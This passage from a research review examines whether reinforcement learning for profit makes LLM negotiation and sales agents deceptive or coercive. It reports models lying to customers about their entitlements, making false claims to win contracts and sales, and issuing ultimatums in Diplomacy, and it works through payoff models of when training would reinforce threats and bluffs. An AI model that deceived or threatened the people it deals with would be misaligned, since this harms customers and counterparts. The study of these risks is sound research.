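Misrepresentation can explain only a small part of Llama's gain. The detector flagged only 2.6% of pitches. If every flagged pitch won because of its false claim and would otherwise have had an even chance, misrepresentation would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points the model gained. The detector missed two of ten misleading examples in a human check, but allowing for such misses would raise this limit only slightly.

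El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of a life story. All four versions now sold more. Misrepresentation rose by 47% in the Llama version trained on comments, but in the other three it rose by only 6% to 11%, less than the variation between repeated runs of the detector.

The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the pitch from Llama's comment-trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This test doesn't show whether they were responding to false claims or just to better writing.

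The models misrepresented products despite instructions to be truthful. El and Zou did not test a training method to prevent this. They suggest running detectors during training, but caution that any single detector will miss some kinds of bad behaviour.

### When profit training did not increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tests customer-service agents whose employer prefers not to give customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the experimenters ask the model whether the customer is entitled to a refund or other remedy. They score the conversation for lies only if the model answers correctly, so a false denial can't come from ignorance of the rule.

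Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these conversations before training. The researchers then trained it towards the company's preferred outcome using three methods, including GRPO, and the rate stayed between 50% and 53%. When they selected training examples specifically for lying, the rate was between 52% and 55%, compared with 47% in a separate baseline, but the difference was within the margin of error.

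This doesn't rule out an effect. Only 10% of the original model's conversations ended as the company wanted, so the model had few successes to learn from, and the GRPO run lasted just 50 updates. The high starting rate of lying also matters, since the instruction to save the company money was enough to produce lying in half of the conversations before training. The untrained bargainers were likewise already misleading each other.

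Changing a model's instructions can have a larger effect. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models competed for contracts, reviewed what happened and rewrote their own strategies, while their weights stayed fixed. With no instruction about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the fraction of its messages containing deception from 64% to 78%. Even before the rewrite, it told at least one falsehood in 94% of sessions.

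The researchers also told some models to favour honest strategies. With this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and deceived in only about 40% of its messages. But it put more falsehoods into those fewer deceptive messages, making more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for models without the guidance.

### Training models to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to reduce deception with RL, using the same belief-based measure they applied to Facebook's game. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. If the agent's hints raise that to 90%, the buyer's belief has moved 40 percentage points further from the truth. The researchers use another language model to estimate the beliefs, add up the changes over all the features of the house, and divide by the number of messages from the agent.

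This measure can detect a misleading impression even if every sentence is true. Across 60 conversations, it correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages. A score of 0.49 doesn't mean that half of the statements were false.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to persuade a buyer to visit a house.

| Version | Task reward | Misleading effect |
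|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| RL against misleading the buyer | 0.40 | 0.11 |

RL cut the misleading effect by 78% compared with the instruction-tuned model. It also lowered the task reward by a quarter, although the paper describes performance as not significantly reduced. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced the misleading effect less but didn't lower the reward, so it looks like the better choice for a company that wants both honesty and sales.

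The version trained only for reward offers little evidence that success requires deception, because training lowered its reward and barely changed its misleading effect.

Prompting the model to be truthful was a simpler fix, but it was unreliable. With such a prompt, Gemma-2-27B scored 0.33 for misleading the buyer, while Llama-3-70B scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison.

Ordinary training on human preferences does not reliably make models more honest either. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models trained this way were more misleading about houses than their original versions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise links preference training to indifference to the truth. In Facebook's game of books, hats and balls, however, the deception score fell from 0.33 to 0.16 for the smaller Llama model and stayed at 0.31 for the larger one. Telling models to maximise their own points in that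 game made them less misleading, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pursuing profit simply led to deception.

Honest examples also reduced lying in customer service. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of lying fell from 51% to 40% when it was trained on conversations in which customers got what they were owed.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) changes the model while it is running instead of retraining it. The researchers found a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity that distinguishes lies from honest answers. They then shifted the activity towards honesty while the model tried to sell a product over three rounds of conversation. The model usually became more honest and sold less. But at a given level of honesty, it sold more than models adjusted only through the prompt.

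## Whether training for payoff teaches threats

Training for profit has taught models to open with extreme offers, hold firm and, in some tests, mislead. Whether it also teaches them to threaten is unknown. None of the papers on bargaining over prices or shared items, from Facebook's in 2017 to those of 2026, reports how often its agents made threats before and after training. In nearly all of these experiments, agents had no way to carry out a threat. The closest evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, where ultimatums seem to have become more common during training, but the researchers measured this only indirectly.

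### What the agents can do to each other

Apart from talking, agents in the main test settings have few moves.

| Setting | Moves besides talking | Worst that one side can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls | Enter a split, give up | Both score zero |
| Consumer goods, one buyer | Bid, accept, reject, quit | No sale |
| One seller, several buyers | Choose a buyer, offer, accept | No sale to that buyer |
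| Groceries, both sides offering at once | Name a price | No sale |

A negotiator can end up worse off than with no deal only by agreeing to a bad price, as some weak sellers did against o3. A buyer can threaten to ruin the seller's reputation, but it can't carry out the threat because it has no command for posting a review. The insulting sellers used to test the trained buyer could likewise make only empty threats.

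The strongest move an agent can actually make is to refuse a deal, in which case both sides lose their share of the surplus. An agent can therefore follow through on an ultimatum ("80% or no deal"), but not on a threat to leave the counterpart worse off than if they had never met.

### When an ultimatum pays

Suppose an agent can always settle for half the surplus, a payoff of 0.5. It could instead demand 80% and refuse anything less. The counterpart gives in with probability p, and otherwise both get nothing. The ultimatum's average payoff is 0.8p, which is more than 0.5 when p is above 0.625.

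RL can find this threshold without estimating p. In a GRPO group of eight negotiations, for example, the agent might settle four times and issue an ultimatum four times.

| Ultimatums that succeed | Advantage of each settlement | Of each success | Of each failure | Total for the ultimatums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | −0.20 | +1.00 | −2.20 | +0.80 |
| Two of four | +0.17 | +1.22 | −1.57 | −0.70 |

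If three ultimatums succeed and one fails, the update favours ultimatums on balance, even though it strongly discourages the one that failed, but if only two succeed, it favours settling. So the same agent with the same reward can learn either habit, depending on how often its training partner gives in. Facebook's agents, for example, learned to insist by training with a partner that usually gave in.

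### Adding a way to do harm

Now give the buyer a button that posts a damaging review. Pressing it costs the buyer 0.1 of the surplus in time and trouble. The buyer demands 80%, threatens to post the review if the seller refuses, and always follows through. If the seller yields with probability q, the buyer's average payoff is

payoff = 0.8q − 0.1(1 − q)

This beats settling when q is above 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.667. For any cost c, the threshold is (0.5 + c) / (0.8 + c), so threats that cost more to carry out have to work more often.

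| How often the seller yields | Settle | Ultimatum | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Three times in four | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The buyer has no incentive to threaten a seller that never yields, because every threat gets the lowest reward in its group. But if the seller always yields, the incentive is stronger and the buyer never has to post the review, so training would reinforce even a threat that would be disastrous to carry out.

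If the seller yields equally often to both, the threat never earns more than the ultimatum. But the threat gives the seller more reason to yield. A seller that refuses an ultimatum loses the 0.2 it would have kept. If it would lose another 0.5 from the review, refusing means losing 0.7, and it might even accept a small loss on the sale to avoid that. A threat can therefore win more than the whole surplus, which an ultimatum can't do against a seller that respects its own limit.

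In a single sale, posting the threatened review after the seller refuses lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.1 and brings no benefit. Training for payoff should therefore favour bluffing, at least until sellers learn to ignore the bluff. Posting the review can benefit the buyer if the same seller comes back. A refusal followed by a review leaves the buyer 0.6 worse off than settling, but each later concession gains it an extra 0.3, so two concessions make up the loss. The price experiments score each negotiation separately, so a buyer can't gain from a reputation for carrying out its threats.

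RL also can't reinforce text the model never writes, as Hua and colleagues found with extreme opening offers. A chat model trained to be polite may likewise write too few threats for RL to reinforce, even in a game where threats would increase its payoff.

### Insults and anger on instruction

In several studies, researchers told models to be hostile and observed how their counterparts reacted. The results give some idea of how often pressure works, but they don't show what models would learn from training.

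Bianchi et al. ran an early test in 2024 with GPT-4 on both sides. One player held $100, and if the two couldn't agree on how to split it, both got nothing. In some games, the player without the money had no special instructions. In others, it was told either to fake desperation and beg, or to be "cunning and sly" and to insult and humiliate its opponent. They ran 80 games under each of the three conditions.

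Without special instructions, this player almost never got more than half. The insulting version got the larger part in 82% of the games that ended in an uneven split. Its average payoff, however, was about $49, roughly the same as without the insults, because some of its negotiations ended with nothing. (The paper also states that both kinds of behaviour raised payoffs in every game, which this result contradicts.)

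In one printed exchange, the insulting player answered an offer of half with contempt, demanded at least $70 and eventually got $65. If $65 was typical of its deals, its average of $49 means that about three in four negotiations succeeded. At that rate, insults earned it no more on average than the $49 it could have had by being polite.

Neither instruction called for threats, but refusal hurts the first player more in this game than in an ordinary sale, because that player loses $100 it already held.

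*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, a 2025 study of a similar buying and selling game, found that the effect of an aggressive personality depended on the opponent. Competitive or cunning sellers won often and got high prices from altruistic or cooperative buyers. With the roles reversed, the aggressive buyers paid much less.

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 350 products.

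| Buyer | Deal rate |
|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% |
| No emotion | 15.33% |
| Happy | 28.91% |

All the rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations. Even allowing for that, angry buyers almost never closed a deal.

Sellers lowered their prices nearly three times as steeply for angry buyers as for happy ones, so seller resistance does not explain why anger fails. In this game, the buyer decides whether to accept the seller's price, reject it or keep talking, and angry buyers ended 87% of their negotiations by rejecting the price. A buyer trained for payoff could learn to keep the angry tone and accept the lower price.

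The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The instruction for anger includes resisting "aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not a buyer. However, Luca and colleagues found similar deal rates when the prompt named only the emotion.

### Training in games where a move can hurt

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small models on repeated games, including Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets about 1 point and the other gets about 3. If both go straight, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Going straight is therefore like carrying out a threat, because it hurts both drivers unless the other one swerves.

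When two ordinary learners trained together, one always ended up swerving, but which one varied from run to run. Each averaged 2.00 points across runs. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", whose training reward covered 100 rounds during which its opponent updated five times, so it could earn reward by changing what its opponent learned. Early in training, the shaper almost stopped swerving. Its opponent learned to give way, and the final scores were 2.98 for the shaper and 1.01 for the opponent. The shaper still scored 2.95 against an opponent that initially swerved only about a quarter of the time.

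This is the clearest case in which RL taught a language model to risk mutual harm because its counterpart would back down. But each move was a single token, so the models couldn't send each other threats or any other messages.

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when the counterpart retaliates. In one of their games, two players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins, which are worth ten times as much to one of them. The game repeats, and the player who values the coins more changes. Ordinary RL made agents greedy here too, but another method, Advantage Alignment, taught agents to favour a partner after doing well themselves and to work against it after doing badly. In a game printed in the paper, one such agent claimed coins greedily after its partner had done so, then returned to sharing once the partner did.

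| Agent | Partner | Agent's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always cooperates | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Greedy | Punishes greed | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| Punishes greed | Punishes greed | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Greed works best against a partner that tolerates it. An agent can do better by cooperating if its partner punishes greed, and new agents trained with ordinary RL against a fixed punisher learned to cooperate. New agents trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, which used little reasoning, learned to exploit it. The tactic the researchers describe was a false statement, not a threat. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins.

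A player loses little by punishing in this game, because claiming everything also protects its own share against a greedy partner. The researchers report the punishing moves but give no count of spoken warnings. The method was also unreliable, since two of its eight training runs produced greedy players.

Costly punishment has been tested only on models not trained for payoff. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and can then spend tokens to penalise one another. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the human experiment that the paper replicates, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the models. Models punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, and models that contributed more were punished more. RL that started from such models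 would have few well-aimed threats to reinforce.

### Ultimatums in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and move armies and fleets to capture territories called supply centres. They exchange messages freely, and a player who threatens to invade can carry out the threat.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B on this game. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 point for each it lost. It also earned smaller rewards for holding more centres than it started with and for sending messages. The researchers then studied 900 games from a successful run of 25 updates.

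They passed the transcripts through another model, Google's Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Rather than counting threats, they looked for patterns that became stronger in the agent's writing during training, and had a language model group and name them. One group that became stronger consisted of ultimatums that offered two choices with "clear consequences", and another consisted of claims of military strength and threats of force.

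The researchers also asked volunteers to say which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Without a hint, they were right 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they were told that ultimatums increase with training, but only to 62% with a hint about military strength. Each hint got only about 15 answers on average, and the researchers had chosen late excerpts in which the relevant pattern was active but picked the early ones at random. Volunteers could therefore do well by recognising an ultimatum, even if ultimatums had been equally common early in training.

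The increase could also have causes other than successful coercion. The agent received 0.02 points per message in some phases of the game and learned to send duplicates, so the total amount of threatening language could grow even if the fraction of threatening messages stayed the same. It also adopted a Napoleon persona, using royal titles and talking of empire, which may have led it to issue more ultimatums.

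One of the three printed examples of ultimatums ties an attack to a condition, as a threat does. In it, the agent demands that a fleet leave the English Channel and promises in exchange to "immediately cease my move on ENG". The other two mainly announce attacks that are already under way.

To see whether the learned behaviours helped, Yan and colleagues described ten of them, including ultimatums, in the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They added all ten behaviours at once, so the result doesn't show whether the ultimatums contributed. The gain itself may also not be statistically significant. The reported significance test fits 20 games per version, but the paper describes ten, and with ten games the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

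Even a clear rise in threats here would not show whether training has the same effect in a sale. Capturing a supply centre earns the agent a point, so it can gain from invading even if nobody gives in, while the buyer with the review button only loses by carrying out the threat.

### How to count a threat

Two recent studies of bargaining between models contain rules that researchers could apply to existing transcripts. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 negotiate over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven cars, while a third copy labelled each message.

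| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| Gives reasons for the speaker's own claim | Evidence |
| Calls the other side's claim unrealistic | Dismiss |
| Tells the other side to lower its claim | Push |
| "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" | Threat |

The rule for the agents' private notes requires a threat to include a condition, a response by the speaker, and a disadvantage for the other side. An aggressive tone alone is not enough, and neither is a warning that the talks may fail, unless the speaker uses the warning as leverage.

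This definition doesn't require harm. If these negotiations fail, each side gets road space in proportion to its traffic, so raising a claim can't push the other side below that amount. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) has a similar label and gives a more harmful example, in which an agent threatens to take all of a disputed resource, which would annul both players' results.

The main text of the road study gives no count of threats, but it reports that the two sides reached agreement in about 30% of negotiations when both were told to maximise their own share, and in nearly all when both were told to be fair. As with the angry buyers, the instructions had a large effect without any training.

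Applying the same rule to trained bargainers would take little effort. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their trained buyer in 512 negotiations (four for each of 128 products) and the untrained version in the same number. Counting threats in both sets would show whether training had changed the rate. Finding no threats in 512 negotiations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

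### Two readings of the missing threats

Threats may be absent from the printed price negotiations because they don't raise the buyer's payoff. A low opening bid and a claimed final offer already win most of the surplus, and a seller has little reason to fear a buyer that can't harm it. If threats had changed the price anyway, RL could have reinforced them over tens of thousands of practice negotiations, provided that the model sometimes wrote them.

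Alternatively, the settings may leave no room for threats, since they offer no harmful action and no later dealings in which a reputation could matter. In the donation experiment by Sadab and colleagues, the instructions even forbade threats. If so, the results are little guide to how a purchasing agent would behave when it can post reviews, cancel other orders or deal with the same supplier every week. The results from Chicken support this explanation, since a model there did learn to risk mutual harm once the game allowed it and the opponent gave way. This evidence is weak, though, because that model was small and couldn't communicate in words.

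An experiment could separate the two by training the same buyer with and without the review button. A program would play the seller and yield to threats at a fixed rate. The starting model would be trained on a few example threats so that it made some for RL to reinforce or discourage. If posting a review lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.1 and the other payoffs are as above, threats should die out when the seller yields half the time and become more common when it yields four times in five. Counting the posted reviews as well would show whether the buyer had learned to carry out its threats or only to make them.

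## Stronger, varied and human counterparts

RL reinforces whatever works on the counterpart used in training, even if it fails on others. Researchers have therefore tried stronger counterparts, groups of different models, and counterparts that learn at the same time as the agent. In one comparison, training against a strong fixed model made a 9-billion-parameter agent much better against unfamiliar models, and training against a counterpart that kept learning helped somewhat more. Negotiating with people is a different test because they refuse lopsided deals that a simulated counterpart would accept.

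### When a tactic works on only one partner

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the static-counterpart mismatch and measures it as the agent's average reward against its training partner minus its average reward against the counterparts it meets later.

Suppose a bicycle buyer learns to bid very low and never raise its bid. Its training partner gives in 80% of the time, and the buyer then gets 90% of the surplus. Otherwise there is no deal and the reward is zero, so the buyer's average reward is 0.72. If later sellers give in only 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.18, so the mismatch between the training partner and these sellers lowers the average reward by 0.54.

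Wang and colleagues prove that this gap equals a covariance:

mismatch = Cov(reward, 1 − w)

Here w is the probability that later sellers give a particular set of replies, divided by the probability that the training partner gives them. For the bicycle, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 when the seller gives in and 0.8/0.2 = 4 when it refuses. Over the training negotiations, 1 − w averages zero, so the covariance is the average of reward × (1 − w), or 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. The mismatch is large when an agent earns its rewards from replies that other counterparts seldom give. But the formula holds for any agent, so it can't show how common the problem is.

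### Two negotiators that learn together

In isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL), two models with separate weights negotiate, and both learn from the same conversations. Each model has its own reward, and GRPO compares its attempts only with one another. An update changes only the probability of words that the model itself wrote.

Two models that change at once can destabilise each other, as Facebook found in 2017. In their sales task, the researchers therefore made one side face an older version of the other about 30% of the time. They also updated the simulated customer half as often as the seller, and in much smaller steps.

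They first used Facebook's game of books, hats and balls, with Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained other agents against a fixed counterpart, either an untrained Qwen model of the same size or the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested every agent on 1,000 new scenarios against DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 (a strong model that none of the agents had trained with) and a copy of itself.

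The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agents. Each cell gives the deal rate and then the payoff in points out of 10.

| Training partner | With that partner | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen | 90%, 6.8 | 60%, 1.9 | 79%, 2.9 | 56%, 3.4 |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86%, 5.3 | 86%, 5.3 | 88%, 5.2 | 46%, 3.0 |
| Learning partner (Agent 0) | 97%, 5.5 | 98%, 5.7 | 95%, 5.6 | 72%, 5.0 |
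| Learning partner (Agent 1) | 97%, 7.9 | 93%, 5.7 | 93%, 6.3 | 71%, 4.9 |

The payoff of the agent trained against the fixed Qwen model fell from 6.8 points to 2.9 against GLM-5.2 and 1.9 against DeepSeek. Only part of this drop came from lost deals. The stronger models also got much better terms from the agent, whose average in the deals it closed fell from 7.6 points to between 3 and 4.

The payoff of the agent trained against DeepSeek barely fell when it faced GLM-5.2. Training against a fixed counterpart therefore doesn't have to produce a narrow agent, at least if that counterpart is strong and the new counterpart is of similar quality. Replacing Qwen with DeepSeek as the training partner raised the payoff against GLM-5.2 by 2.3 points. Joint training added another 0.4 to 1.1 points.

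For Agent 0, that extra gain came entirely from closing more deals, since its terms were no better than the DeepSeek-trained agent's. Agent 1 also got better terms from GLM-5.2. Both outperformed the DeepSeek-trained agent even when negotiating with DeepSeek, which neither had trained against.

Wang and colleagues put much weight on the tests against copies, where the agents trained with fixed partners reached a deal only about half the time. This is a questionable measure of general skill, because two firm bargainers can deadlock with each other while each does well with everyone else. The DeepSeek-trained agent, for example, reached a deal in 88% of its negotiations with GLM-5.2. The jointly trained agents' deal rate also fell against copies, from 97% to about 71%, although the paper's introduction describes them as showing "no such collapse".

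Joint training also led to an uneven split. In their deals with each other, Agent 1 averaged 8.1 points and Agent 0 averaged 5.6.

The researchers also say their agents close the gap to frontier models, which is true of the deal rate. But an untrained GLM-5.2 earned 6.2 points against DeepSeek, half a point more than either trained agent, even though it reached a deal in only 84% of its negotiations.

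#### Selling by telephone

In the other task, which is closer to a real business, an agent calls a potential car buyer and tries to get permission to add them on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, for a follow-up. There is no price to settle, so the task tests persuasion more than bargaining.

The seller and customer models both first imitated about 50,000 real sales calls. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the seller mainly on the outcome and the customer on how realistically it behaved, so the customer had no incentive to give in just to end the call.

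In the tests, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, each of whom took three calls. The paper's main measure counts a customer as won if at least one call succeeds. The jointly trained 9-billion-parameter agent won 89.6% of customers by this measure, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. The table converts the results to the success rate of an average call and shows how often GPT-5.5 found claims that conflicted with or went beyond what the seller knew about the customer.

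| Training | Successful calls, 4B | Successful calls, 9B | Unsupported claims, 4B | Unsupported claims, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real calls only | 2% | 30% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| RL, fixed Qwen customer | 15% | 43% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| RL, fixed DeepSeek customer | 9% | 53% | 25.5% | 9.9% |
| RL, three fixed customers | not tested | 32% | not tested | 8.5% |
| RL, learning customer | 23% | 59% | 28.6% | 8.5% |

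A stronger practice customer helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. The smaller model started with a 2% success rate, so a demanding customer may have given it too few good calls to learn from. A customer that starts weak and improves gradually would avoid that problem, which may be why joint training helped the smaller model most.

RL made unsupported claims more common in all but one of these versions. In the smaller model, joint training nearly tripled them. Some of these claims may be mistakes, so the increase does not measure lying. Still, a company that looked only at successful calls would miss the increase.

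#### Why three customers were worse than one

The agent that practised with customers played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a larger Qwen model, chosen at random, hardly improved on imitation, even though variety should make it harder to exploit one customer's habits. Wang and colleagues suggest that lessons from the three customers interfered with one another. The agent's average reward was 0.41 with DeepSeek, and 0.34 and 0.33 with the other two.

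This is weak evidence against varied partners in general. The researchers report only one such pool, and the agent may have needed more practice with three customers than with one. They write that it did worse than all three agents with a single fixed customer, but their main results include only two such agents of the same size. Their own method also uses a varied pool, made up of a partner's earlier versions, as Piche and colleagues did before them. These versions differ less from one another than three unrelated models do.

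#### What happens without the separation

The seller and customer needed separate rewards. When they shared one, they settled into patterns that raised it without making the seller more persuasive, and the share of customers the seller won over at least once fell from 89.6% to 38.0%.

Keeping separate rewards but computing advantages from a joint average also hurt results. Suppose the seller earns 0.2 and 0.4 on two calls, while the customer earns 0.7 and 0.9. The joint average is 0.55, so an update would discourage even the seller's better call. With this version, the seller won 78.8% of customers.

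When the researchers also removed both the older partners and the uneven update schedule, the seller's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training, and the seller began repeating stock phrases. They stopped the run at round 39 of 90.

During joint training, the seller practised with a simulated customer that kept changing. Its performance with the original simulated customer first improved and then declined. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the seller was not memorising one customer. It also means that a seller can get worse with easy customers as it adapts to hard ones.

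The customers were all simulated. Two people read 200 of the transcripts, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92% of them. This confirms that the simulated customers really consented, but it doesn't show whether real customers would have.

### Self-play against fixed opponents

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, though their aim was to improve general reasoning. They trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small negotiation game. One model played both sides, and each result counted as a win, a loss or a draw.

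One side of a game can have a built-in advantage, such as moving first. The researchers therefore kept a separate running average for each side of each game:

advantage = result − running average for that side

Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before each move.

Models trained against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off in the researchers' broader tests. The model trained against Gemini won none of their games early in training and 62.5% near the end. The self-play model always won about half its games against a recent version of itself, because both kept improving.

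Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as exploitation of Gemini's habits, though a model that was learning to play well in general would also win more often. The levelling off in other tests is better evidence for their interpretation, since an agent with general skills should have kept improving there too.

The negotiation results are less impressive than the comparison suggests. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

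| Model | Wins in the negotiation game |
|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% |
| Trained on poker only | 28.7% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses only | 30.5% |
| Trained on all three games | 33.2% |
| Trained on negotiation only | 39.1% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 46.2% |

Training on noughts and crosses alone produced more than 60% of the gain from negotiation practice. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than bargaining skill, perhaps from learning to follow the rules of a game, as in the Berkeley experiment. A standard model tuned to follow instructions did better than all the specially trained ones.

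The win-or-lose scoring also counts a player who gains from a trade as the loser if the other player gains more. A model trained this way has no incentive to find deals that suit both sides.

### Fair and selfish agents with human partners

People punish some of the habits that training with soft partners encourages. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, using small neural networks like Facebook's, and traced the softness to the training data. Most of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to accept a deal however bad it is.

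In one published negotiation, the RL agent and the imitation model divided two books, a hat and three balls. The RL agent took the hat and the balls for 8 points, and the imitation model accepted the books, which were worth nothing to it. The RL agent could have earned the same 8 points from the books and the balls, leaving its partner a hat worth 7, but nothing in its reward favoured that split.

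#### Two ways to teach compromise

The researchers tried changing the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt devised to describe how people dislike unequal outcomes. In the version for a fair agent,

reward = own points − 0.75 × difference between the two sides' points

An 8–0 split then gives a reward of 8 − 6 = 2, while an 8–7 split gives 7.25. A selfish agent gets a reward of 8 for either.

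They also changed the practice partner. Some agents trained with the soft imitation model, and others with an RL agent that was itself selfish or fair. If 20 messages passed without a deal, both sides scored zero. An agent facing a stubborn partner would therefore learn that refusing to compromise could leave it with no points.

Pairing each of two rewards with each of three partners produced six agents, each trained on nearly 16,000 practice negotiations. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent, and each person negotiated only once. Participants received a base payment and could win a bonus in a lottery that took their performance and effort into account.

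| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Deal rate | Agent's payoff | Person's payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 80% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 76% | 5.2 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 90% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 95% | 6.0 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 94% | 6.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 95% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 |

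The top row is the standard method from 2017. Replacing its soft partner with a selfish one cut failed negotiations from about 20% to 10% without changing the reward. A fair practice partner did not help the selfish agent, presumably because the partner was too accommodating for the agent to learn that stubbornness can lose a deal.

#### Who gained from wiser selfishness?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent with a selfish practice partner performed best, but they found no significant differences between the six agents' own payoffs. This agent scored 0.3 points more than the standard agent, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. The people it faced clearly did better, scoring 1.5 points more than those who faced the standard agent.

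The fair agents earned about as much for themselves as the best selfish one. Selfish agents averaged more points in completed deals (6.8 compared with 6.3), but their failed negotiations cancelled the advantage.

The researchers also credit their best agent with finding creative solutions. In their example, a person wanted only the book and asked for it in the opening message, while the agent cared most about the ball. The agent took the ball and two of the three hats, which gave it 7 points and the person 10. But the hats were worth nothing to the person, so the agent could have asked for all three and scored 8 without lowering the person's score.

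People were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better. The best selfish agent was rated almost as highly, and the people who faced it earned more than those who faced any of the others. An agent gains nothing from being liked in a single anonymous negotiation, but Chawla and colleagues note that such ratings matter more when the same two sides meet again.

They also tried to train an agent with a variety of partners, but training became unstable when the partner's model was not fixed. Three years later, IB-RL addresses much the same problem in far larger models by using older partners and updating the customer more slowly.

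### What a test on models leaves out

Researchers have tested only some of the payoff gains with people. Berkeley's fine-tuned model did much better with people, mainly because it learned to complete the game. The larger improvements in price came from tests against other models, including the trained buyer's results against GPT-5.4 and the imitation-trained models' gains against o3-mini. IB-RL's gains also came from tests against other models.

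A human seller who feels insulted may refuse a profitable sale. Chawla and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people reacted strongly to unfair offers from a selfish chatbot. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus from its training seller. If it insisted on the same share with people, it would have to close at least 48% of its negotiations to match the payoff of 0.40 that GPT-5.4 got from that seller. The Facebook agent that was the best deal-maker in simulation closed only 57% of its negotiations with people, while demanding a smaller share.

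Repeat dealings make hard bargaining less attractive still. Suppose a buyer could take half the surplus from a supplier that then comes back 90% of the time. Its expected total over the whole relationship is

0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 times the surplus from one sale

A buyer that takes 84% earns more at first but ends up with less if its harsh terms make the supplier less than about 83% likely to return. The rewards in the price experiments don't include this loss. A reputation for tough terms could also put off suppliers that have never dealt with the buyer.

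Use by real sellers would supply the missing evidence. *FishBargain* (2025) describes a bargaining agent for people who sell second-hand goods on Xianyu, a Chinese online flea market. One part extracts prices from the conversation, another plans the next move and a third writes the message, much like the three-part system that He and colleagues built in 2018. The researchers say the agent helps sellers with little time or skill make more deals, but they describe the project as only just started.

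A field trial could offer such an agent to randomly chosen sellers and compare them with sellers who bargain for themselves. The trial would need to record prices, abandoned conversations, complaints and whether buyers return.

### Agents that bargain on someone's behalf

Some future counterparts will be other people's agents, and tests between models are more relevant to those negotiations. Even then, an agent may face tactics that no person would think of using on another person.

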